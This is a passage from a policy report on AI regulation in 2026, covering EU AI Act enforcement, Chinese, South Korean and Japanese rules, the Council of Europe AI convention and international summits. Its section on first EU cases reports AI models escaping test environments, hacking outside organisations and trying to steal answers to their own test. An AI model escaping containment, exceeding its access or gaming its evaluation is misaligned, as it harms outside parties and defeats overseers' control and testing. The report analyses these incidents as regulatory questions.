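The AI Office may be limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. Earlier in 2026 it employed 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus gave the office more companies and systems to supervise. It calls for the Commission to provide adequate staff and money but does not set an amount. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics were complaining about the pace of enforcement and its resources.

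### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first hard cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and tried to steal the answers to their own test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

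As a first step, the Commission requested information from selected developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it had done so by early September, without naming the developers. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission says it also called a special meeting of the scientific panel on October 9 to discuss loss of control.

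On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not opened a formal case against either company by early December, four months after it gained its powers.

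The Act may not cover the two escapes, because it exempts research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market, and both happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

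Whether the Act applies could depend on whether the model was already on the market when it escaped. If it was, the developer already had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and it is hard to see why a later test should suspend that duty. The lawyers' argument is much stronger for an unreleased model. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Act has a serious gap, because developers first learn what a new model can do during internal tests, and an escaped model can cause damage whether or not it is on sale. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act would avoid this gap because they could also cover unreleased models.

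### Was the delay a retreat or a repair?

Critics can read the Omnibus as a retreat under pressure. Industry has repeatedly attacked the Act as a burden that makes companies spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on the EU's economy has shaped Commission policy, joined businesses in calling for a delay. The Trump administration has been hostile to EU technology rules in general. After the Commission fined Google about €890 million under a competition law in July 2026, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warns in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that Washington may treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American companies.

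The EU says the high-risk rules could not have worked on time. The Omnibus gives late standards and late national authorities as the reasons for the new dates, and both delays were real and visible before the Commission proposed any change. Starting the rules in August 2026 would have given companies duties that were hard to interpret and that most countries were not ready to supervise. The National Law Review, a legal news site, says it would be a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause.

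The EU's choice of what to postpone looks more like an attempt to fix the Act than a concession to Washington. Most of the leading developers of general-purpose models are American, and the dates for the rules on those models did not change. The tariff threat over the Google fine came after Parliament and the member states had approved the Omnibus in June, so it cannot have influenced their votes. But American officials had objected to EU technology rules before then, and fear of a trade dispute could still slow enforcement.

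But missing standards cannot explain why the EU weakened the duty on staff knowledge or shortened the registration form. The reason given in the Omnibus for these changes is to reduce costs, especially for smaller companies, which is also what industry wanted. The Commission was also responsible for some of the missing preparation. In April 2025 its spokesman said it might offer temporary alternatives if the standards were late, but the Omnibus lists "alternative guidance" among the things that were delayed.

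The 16-month postponement for high-risk uses is roughly as long as the delay in the standards, which are 14 to 16 months late. The new date therefore looks like a reasonable correction for now, while the lighter duties look more like a concession to business. The postponement did not itself produce standards or regulators, and it meant that governments that had missed their deadline did not have to enforce the high-risk rules in 2026. If the standards and regulators are in place by mid-2027, legislators will need a different justification to postpone the rules again.

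## China, South Korea and Japan: what a count of statutes misses

By Stanford HAI's count for the G20, China has passed one AI-related law since 2016, the same number as Argentina, Canada and India, while South Korea has passed 17 and Japan 10. China regulates AI more than its total suggests. Since 2023, companies have needed clearance from the Chinese authorities to offer most chatbots to the public. South Korea has suspended the fines in its main AI law until January 2027, and Japan's main AI law has no penalties.

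### In China, ministries make the rules

The Index includes only Chinese laws that the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee has passed. But the State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue binding regulations, and ministries can do so on the subjects they supervise. China's main AI rules come from ministries and agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so a count of statutes leaves them out.

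| Subject | Public draft | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 1, 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; do not use people's habits to charge them unfair prices; protect delivery workers whose orders an algorithm assigns |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | January 10, 2023 | Check users' identities; label realistic fakes; tell users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice |
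| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 15, 2023 | Use lawful training data; protect personal information; keep banned content out of the output |
| Labels on AI content | September 2024 | September 1, 2025 | Add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata; platforms must check for hidden labels |

Each set of rules took a year or less to go from public draft to binding duty, and the generative AI rules took four months. The EU's AI Act took 3.8 years to reach its first duty. The Chinese ministries were faster partly because they did not need a vote in a legislature.

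Public consultation still changed the rules on generative AI. The draft would have required everything a model produces to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts companies and researchers that do not offer their models to the public in China.

Because ministries made these rules, the fines in them are small. The State Council generally limits fines that a ministry creates on its own to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and the rules on recommendation algorithms set their maximum fine at that limit. A company that also breaks a statute, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, can pay far more. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service, which a large company probably fears more than the fine.

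China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an interview with two Chinese legal scholars, defends the practice of writing targeted rules first and a general law later. It argues that the risks of AI differ too much between industries for one broad law to be precise. But it recommends that China eventually move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce.

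### How a chatbot gets clearance

Providers must file with the CAC if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that covers most chatbots open to the public. For a recommendation algorithm, the company files within ten working days after launch and includes an assessment of its own system. The procedure for generative AI comes before launch and works much like a licence:

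1. The company tests its model against a national security standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the model itself and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
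4. The CAC adds the service to a public register, and the company must display its filing number.

A company that builds its product on a model already in the register goes through a shorter local procedure.

The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's history and political system, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

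The CAC reported that 346 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of March 2025. In June 2025 the agency said that, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts.

These figures show that the system operates, which nobody can yet show for the EU's high-risk rules. They are weaker evidence of how strict the system is. The register lists the services that passed but not those that failed or never applied, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate. The campaign figures come from the regulator and combine very different offences, from unregistered services to apps that digitally undress people.

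### Safety or control of information

Critics argue that much of this regulation protects the Communist Party's control of information and does little for safety, and the texts largely support them. The rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Services have to file if they could influence public opinion, regardless of whether they could cause physical harm. The 31 risks in the 2024 standard include political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of business secrets, but none involves a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

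The exemption for models that are not open to the public is a bigger problem for severe risk. A company that trains a model with dangerous cyber abilities and uses it only internally does not have to file it. The EU's exemption for research and testing leaves a similar gap, but EU law at least requires developers to assess systemic risks once a model is on the market.

Even so, not all of these rules are about politics. Labels on synthetic media can help against fraud, and the protections for delivery workers have little to do with censorship. The filing system also gives Chinese officials a routine power to test models before release, which most governments lack. They could add tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons without building a new system, though they would need specialists to write and run them.

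Chinese official documents increasingly address severe risks. Under the 2024 standard, companies should be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, published voluntary safety commitments. In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee discussed loss of control at more length in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI that calls on the state to improve how it monitors and assesses AI risks.

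None of these documents requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities. The standard includes a warning but no test, the framework is voluntary, and the new article is directed at the state rather than companies. China had also drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). A count of statutes leaves these standards out, but the total doesn't show how many of them deal with severe risks.

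### The general AI law that has not arrived

China's State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. Members of the National People's Congress (NPC) have also repeatedly proposed one. They submitted 268 bills on all subjects in 2025, but the committees' year-end reports contained no meaningful news on an AI law, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

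In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation (China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026)). In November an official at China's planning agency, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, went further and said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Three days later the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), but China still had no general AI law.

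Academics have written several drafts in the meantime. Zhejiang University published the second version of its proposal on November 7, according to a news report that Cowhig (2026) translated. The proposal focuses on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. It would require that users be able to set an agent's purpose, powers and time limit, and to suspend or revoke its authority. An agent would not be allowed to widen its own powers by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. For example, an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not also order a meal.

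The university's draft has no official status. If the NPC passes a general law, China's total in the Index will rise from one to two, whether the law adds new duties or only repeats what the ministries already require.

### South Korea's framework act

South Korea has put its main AI rules in a statute, the AI Framework Act, which is meant both to promote the technology and to make it trustworthy. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it in December 2024. A simple count would show one law from 19 bills, an enactment rate of about 5 percent, even though the bills were combined rather than rejected.

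The act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products on someone else's model, but not those that only use AI internally, as the lawyer 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, explains. Their duties depend on the kind of system:

- **Generative AI:** Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses AI and label what it generates. Realistic fake sounds, images and video need a clearer label.
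- **High-impact AI:** This covers certain systems that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights, for example in lending, hiring or medical care. Companies must work out whether their system qualifies before they offer it, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it does, they must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and keep a human in charge.
- **Very large models:** Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, as in California's SB 53.

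The last of these duties makes the act partly a frontier safety law, which neither China nor Japan has at the national level. But the penalties are very light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with $1 million per violation in California. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about AI. If a company neglects the safety duties for very large models, the ministry can fine it only after it ignores an order to comply.

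The government has suspended both investigations and fines for at least a year, until January 2027. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for more time in December. The federation argued that the ministry still had not finalised its detailed criteria for high-impact AI, so companies might build systems to a provisional standard and then have to rebuild them. In a survey of 101 startups published in January, only 2 percent had a compliance plan and were working on it.

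Some evidence supports the complaint that the rules are unclear. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact, so these two basic subjects made up 71 percent of the total. Official guidance lets a company use an invisible watermark, but the company must then also tell users in words or speech that AI made the content, so the watermark saves it little trouble. An amendment before the National Assembly would divide the labelling duties between model developers and the companies that use their models.

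But those questions are about labels and hiring software, so they are a poor reason to delay enforcement against the few companies that might train a very large model. The government could start enforcing the safety duties in January and give everyone else more time.

South Korea seems more inclined to keep regulation light in all areas. 박 (2026) writes in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* that a study group set up by the ministry favours keeping the current minimum of regulation, because AI has caused no particular problems so far and global competition is fierce. The group would handle AI agents under existing law and voluntary guidelines for now. It did not discuss whether to extend the suspension of fines, and the government has yet to decide.

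Counting South Korea's recent additions to its AI policy as regulation would also be misleading. In July, amendments to the framework act took effect that direct public bodies to consider AI products first and provide help for people who struggle to use AI (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). National ethics principles followed in August, but they have no legal force (Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026)).

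In *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 김 (2026) reports that South Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy decided in November that the government should amend existing laws before writing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the framework act does not cover and which will get separate legislation. The Index tries to count each law only once, so even a major amendment to the act might not raise South Korea's total.

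### Japan's law without penalties

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act to encourage AI research and use. The act sets out responsibilities for the national government, local governments, research institutions and businesses. It requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, according to Stanford HAI.

The act requires businesses to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no penalty for refusing. If improper use of AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and offer guidance or advice. The government did this in January 2026, when it asked Elon Musk's company X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of real people.

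The government justified this approach by arguing that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and that criminal law and industry rules could deal with misuse. The restraint was deliberate, since Japan published its reasons, relied on named laws and had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024 to study how to evaluate models. But the institute cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing, and criminal law mostly works after the harm is done. Guidance may be enough for a company that wants to keep the government's goodwill, but it offers little protection against a foreign developer that sees no advantage in cooperating.

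### The three systems side by side

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the main rules | Ministries and agencies, led by the CAC | The National Assembly, with details from the government | Parliament, with a plan from the government |
| Do they bind companies? | Yes | Yes | Only a duty to cooperate |
| Who faces penalties | Companies that offer AI services, through fines or suspension | Companies that offer AI products, but not before January 2027 | Nobody, under this act |
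| Severe risk | Mostly in standards and voluntary documents | A duty on developers of very large models | Research and guidance |

South Korea has the most laws of the three, but China leads in duties that an authority already enforces. South Korea is ahead on severe risk, at least in the text of its laws. Japan's promotion act contains no enforceable duty for companies, yet it adds as much to the Index as South Korea's framework act.

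The Index could correct China's total by including ministry rules, but the ranking would still be misleading unless it included similar rules for every other country. South Korea's computing threshold, for example, comes from a government decree, and American agencies issue dozens of AI-related documents a year.

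## The Council of Europe AI convention: 21 signatures, one ratification

The first treaty on how governments should handle AI opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and more than two years later it is still not in force. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European countries separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its members, the EU and 11 non-member states negotiated the treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty countries and the EU have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it. The convention will not bind any of them, including the EU, until four more signatories ratify it.

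### What the convention requires

The convention puts duties on governments, which must then deal with companies through their own laws and policies. The table lists the main duties (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Article | What each party must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3: scope | Apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities, and of companies acting on their behalf | How to deal with all other companies |
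| 14: remedies | Let people complain to an authority, and make sure they can get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially shaped | Which systems affect human rights "significantly" enough |
| 15: safeguards | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI | When such notice is appropriate |
| 16: risk and impact management | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | When to require tests before first use, and whether to ban any use |
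| 24: reporting | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that | Nothing much, since the parties set the format together |
| 26: oversight | Have independent bodies with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance | Whether to set up new bodies or use existing ones |

If a city uses software to decide who gets housing benefit and the software rejects a family's application, the family should be able to find out enough to challenge the decision and complain to an authority. The government would also need measures to check and keep monitoring such software for risks like discrimination.

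Many countries could meet these duties without a new law. The convention requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws on discrimination or data protection can count. Guidance and other measures without legal force can also count, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties don't have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does cover police work, unless national security is at stake. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

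Parties to the convention report on their own measures, a Conference of the Parties discusses problems and makes recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no inspectors, fines or court of its own, and a party can leave with three to four months' notice.

### The choice over private companies

Each party must address the risks from private companies that do not act for the state, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, the second option can include voluntary measures, so a government could in principle rely on company pledges.

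When they sign or ratify, parties must declare whether they will apply the convention's provisions to companies or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record of signatures and ratifications, shows only three such declarations. The EU and Norway chose to apply the provisions, with the EU doing so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify, so their signatures do not yet show what they would require of AI companies.

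### How far it reaches severe risk

The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its text never mentions frontier models, weapons or loss of control. It has no computing threshold and does not require developers to report safety incidents.

A broad reading of the treaty would still cover some severe risks. An AI-run cyberattack that shuts down hospitals threatens the right to life, and Article 16 requires governments to consider how severe and how likely a harm is. The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control when it recommends that human oversight of AI decisions affecting human rights include, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override. But that passage is mainly about decisions such as refusing someone a benefit, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

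The exception for risky tests could matter more, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The convention's research exemption does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, and a test that ends with a model hacking other organisations arguably interferes with them. However, the EU plans to implement the convention through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so any gap in those laws would probably remain.

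Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would do little about the most dangerous AI systems, because it leaves bans and moratoria to each government and does not cover military AI.

### Four more ratifications, three of them from members

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Ratification by the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay would not be enough, because none of them is a member state.

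The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last of these ratifications. If the remaining four were completed before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force by April 1, 2027.

The convention had ten signatories, including the EU, on the day it opened for signature, and the total has since slowly grown to 21. Eunews reported that the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that day that ratifications would follow quickly. The first came 20 months later, when the EU ratified on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The latest change in the Dutch Treaty Database is Albania's signature on June 15.

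The database listed no second ratification as of October 23, 2026, and no news of one had appeared by early December. Entries have been added 4 to 31 days after the event, so a very recent ratification could still be missing.

Thirty-one of the Council of Europe's 46 members have not signed: all 27 EU countries, plus Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Six of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed either. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

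### One ratification for 27 countries

The absence of the EU countries matters less because the EU joined in its own name, and under EU law an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states. Once the convention is in force, it will therefore apply in all 27 countries, in the areas where the EU has the power to act.

The European Parliament consented to the ratification on March 11, 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved the ratification on April 21. The Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2026/1080* (2026), the Polish version of that decision, bases it on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market.

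Counting ratifications therefore understates how many countries the convention would cover. Yet the 27 EU countries do not count toward the threshold, because none of them has ratified as a state. The convention allows them to join individually, but they have little reason to do so when EU law already covers the subject. In practice, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will have to come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

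### Is this slow?

The Council of Europe's older treaty on cybercrime has the same ratification threshold as its AI convention, while its older treaty on data protection needed five ratifications from member states.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications after 27 months | Entry into force | Months from opening to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (Convention 108) | January 1981 | 2 | October 1985 | 56 |
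| Cybercrime (Budapest Convention) | November 2001 | 4 | July 2004 | 31 |
| AI | September 2024 | 1 | – | – |

The AI convention is behind where the cybercrime and data protection treaties were at the same age, though it could still enter into force faster than the data protection treaty did. To match the cybercrime treaty, which took 31 months, it would need its four remaining ratifications by the end of December.

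The EU's role explains part of the difference. Ten ratifications brought the two older treaties into force, and eight of them came from countries that are now in the EU, such as France, Germany and Estonia. On AI, the EU has acted for those countries. The other two ratifications came from Norway and Albania, which have signed the AI convention but not ratified it.

The delay is thus fairly ordinary for a treaty, but it is long compared with the pace of AI development. Even a 31-month wait is enough time for developers to release several generations of models.

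### Why the others have not ratified

The British government has avoided saying when it will ratify the convention. Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also advises a law firm on AI policy, asked for a date in February. The minister, Lord Leong, replied by listing international bodies that Britain works with.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026) records that Clement-Jones asked again in June and quoted the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and allowed regulation sector by sector.

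That answer makes the delay harder to understand. Ratifying the convention should be easy if Britain's current approach already fits it, but if ratification means improving existing laws, the government has to decide which ones and find time in Parliament.

Britain may also just be slow to ratify treaties. In May 2025 it was among the first to sign a Council of Europe convention on protecting lawyers. The UK Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer* (2026) includes a question from March 2026 about what was delaying ratification.

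Norway has more to prepare because it chose the stricter option for companies. The obvious way to meet that commitment is to apply the EU's AI Act, but Norway is outside the EU and has to bring EU market rules into its own law through a separate process. Waiting for that process would be a reasonable cause of delay.

In the United States, the main obstacle to ratification is probably political. The Biden administration signed the convention four months before it left office, and President Trump then reversed much of its AI policy. A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which would be hard to get even under a president who supported the convention.

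Canada and Japan signed the convention on the same day in February 2025, but neither has ratified it. Low priority seems a more likely reason than a lack of strict domestic law. Canada's bill to regulate AI companies died in January 2025 and Japan's main AI law has no penalties, but the convention accepts voluntary measures for private companies.

### Ratifications that never happened

In August 2025 BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems for compliance, updated a news story by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, to say that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on November 1, 2025. The firm named the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified it.

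None of the four has ratified the convention, according to the Dutch database, and France has not signed it. The first ratification, by the EU, came nine months after the update. The error is easy to believe because a fifth ratification in July 2025 would have brought the convention into force on November 1. A company that relied on the update could have spent money preparing for a treaty that had no legal effect.

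Other mistakes come from mixing up the stages of a treaty:

- AlgeriaTech reports that more than 50 countries have signed and that the European Parliament ratified the convention in March 2026. The real number of countries is 20, and the Parliament only gave its consent.
- Digi.no's *Norge har signert juridisk bindende KI-traktat*, a Norwegian news story, describes 57 countries as being behind the convention. That is the number that negotiated it, 46 members and 11 others.
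- European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the March vote as approval of the EU's signature, which the EU had already given in 2024.

Most of these errors make the convention look further along than it is, but European Interest's error suggests that the EU had not yet signed. Readers can catch these errors by checking an official treaty database, which lists signature and ratification dates separately.

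### Was a weaker text worth it?

Early drafts of the convention were stronger than the final text. Stoyanova (2025) compared the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The drafts of June 2022 and early 2023 applied directly to private companies and gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review of decisions. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, and the final text did not restore them.

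The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Civil society groups blamed countries such as the United States for weakening the safeguards and excluding civil society from the drafting. Outsiders can't check how much influence the United States had, because the positions of individual states are secret. The secretariat refused Stoyanova's request for the preparatory documents.

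A 2020 feasibility study gave the drafters three reasons to choose a looser text, a *framework convention*, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each country. It would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could hold back innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by it.

The last of these has not come true so far. The looser text may have helped win the signatures of the United States, Japan and Canada, but none has agreed to be bound. The only ratification came from the EU, whose own law is already stricter than the convention. A tougher treaty might have attracted even fewer countries, though nobody can test that.

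Stoyanova also argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because courts must read them together with human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention could therefore influence rulings in ways that counting ratifications does not measure.

The parties could also add to the convention later, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but it led to the much stricter Montreal Protocol two years later. A similar protocol could cover frontier models. The Conference of the Parties would consider such a protocol, but it will not exist until the convention enters into force.

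## AI summits, G7 pledges and the UN panel: who joins and who follows through

Governments have made most of their international promises on AI in voluntary declarations, which need no ratification and carry no penalty for breaking them. Four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 each ended with such a declaration. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, has added dozens of AI pledges, and the United Nations (UN) has set up a scientific panel and a forum for debate. Signing a declaration obliges a government to do very little, so its later actions are better evidence of its commitment.

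### The four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, especially to prevent misuse and "issues of control".

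Ministers were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. It describes two severe risks, quoted in The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024): an AI system could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement.

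At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused. Other countries also didn't sign, since the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions participants from over 100 countries.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories for its declaration, which China and Russia also endorsed (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The initial signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations, though some headlines counted all 88 as countries (Business Today, *86 countries back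 India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). Three more countries joined later.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable absences | Text on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending | Misuse and problems of control; special responsibility for frontier developers |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight; a promise of shared thresholds |
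| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | United States, Britain | Safety as one of several subjects for "global reflection" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations, later 91 in all | No leading AI power | One of seven pillars is "secure and trusted AI" |

### Did safety lose ground?

The declarations' wording supports the claim that safety lost ground, but the decline began after Seoul, which had the strongest text of the four. The Paris declaration calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW (2025), so "safe" is one of seven adjectives. The signatories also call for a global reflection on safety, sustainable development and innovation, among other things, in a passage quoted by ThePrint. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the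 New Delhi Declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, most of them about access, growth, science and skills.

Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons, which a count of non-participating states does not show. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports. The United States gave no official reason at the time, but Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation".

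The Paris declaration had about twice as many signatories as Seoul's, and New Delhi's had about three times as many, but both had weaker wording on severe risk. This doesn't show that more signatories force vaguer wording, because France and India also had different goals from Britain, such as attracting investment, and might have written a broad declaration even for 30 countries. The United States didn't sign the Paris declaration despite its vague wording, while both the United States and China supported Bletchley's, which mentioned loss of control. But specific wording probably does deter some countries, since China stayed out of the only text that included a promise of thresholds.

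### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The ministers in Seoul pledged to agree on the threshold at which an AI model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. Such a threshold might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Governments would develop proposals "over the coming months", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

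Nine months later, the Paris summit's declaration set no thresholds, and none of the New Delhi summit's seven pillars covers them. Two and a half years after Seoul, the 27 governments have no shared threshold for judging when a new model is dangerous.

Since then, California, New York and Illinois have defined catastrophic risk by casualties and damage, while the EU and South Korea have set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Neither approach does what the ministers promised. The states' definition describes a disaster but not the abilities that would make a model likely to cause one, and computing power measures a model's size rather than its abilities.

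### The network of safety institutes

The Seoul governments did better with a more modest promise. The separate Seoul Declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which fewer countries signed, supported new AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models) and networks between them. An international network started work in San Francisco that November.

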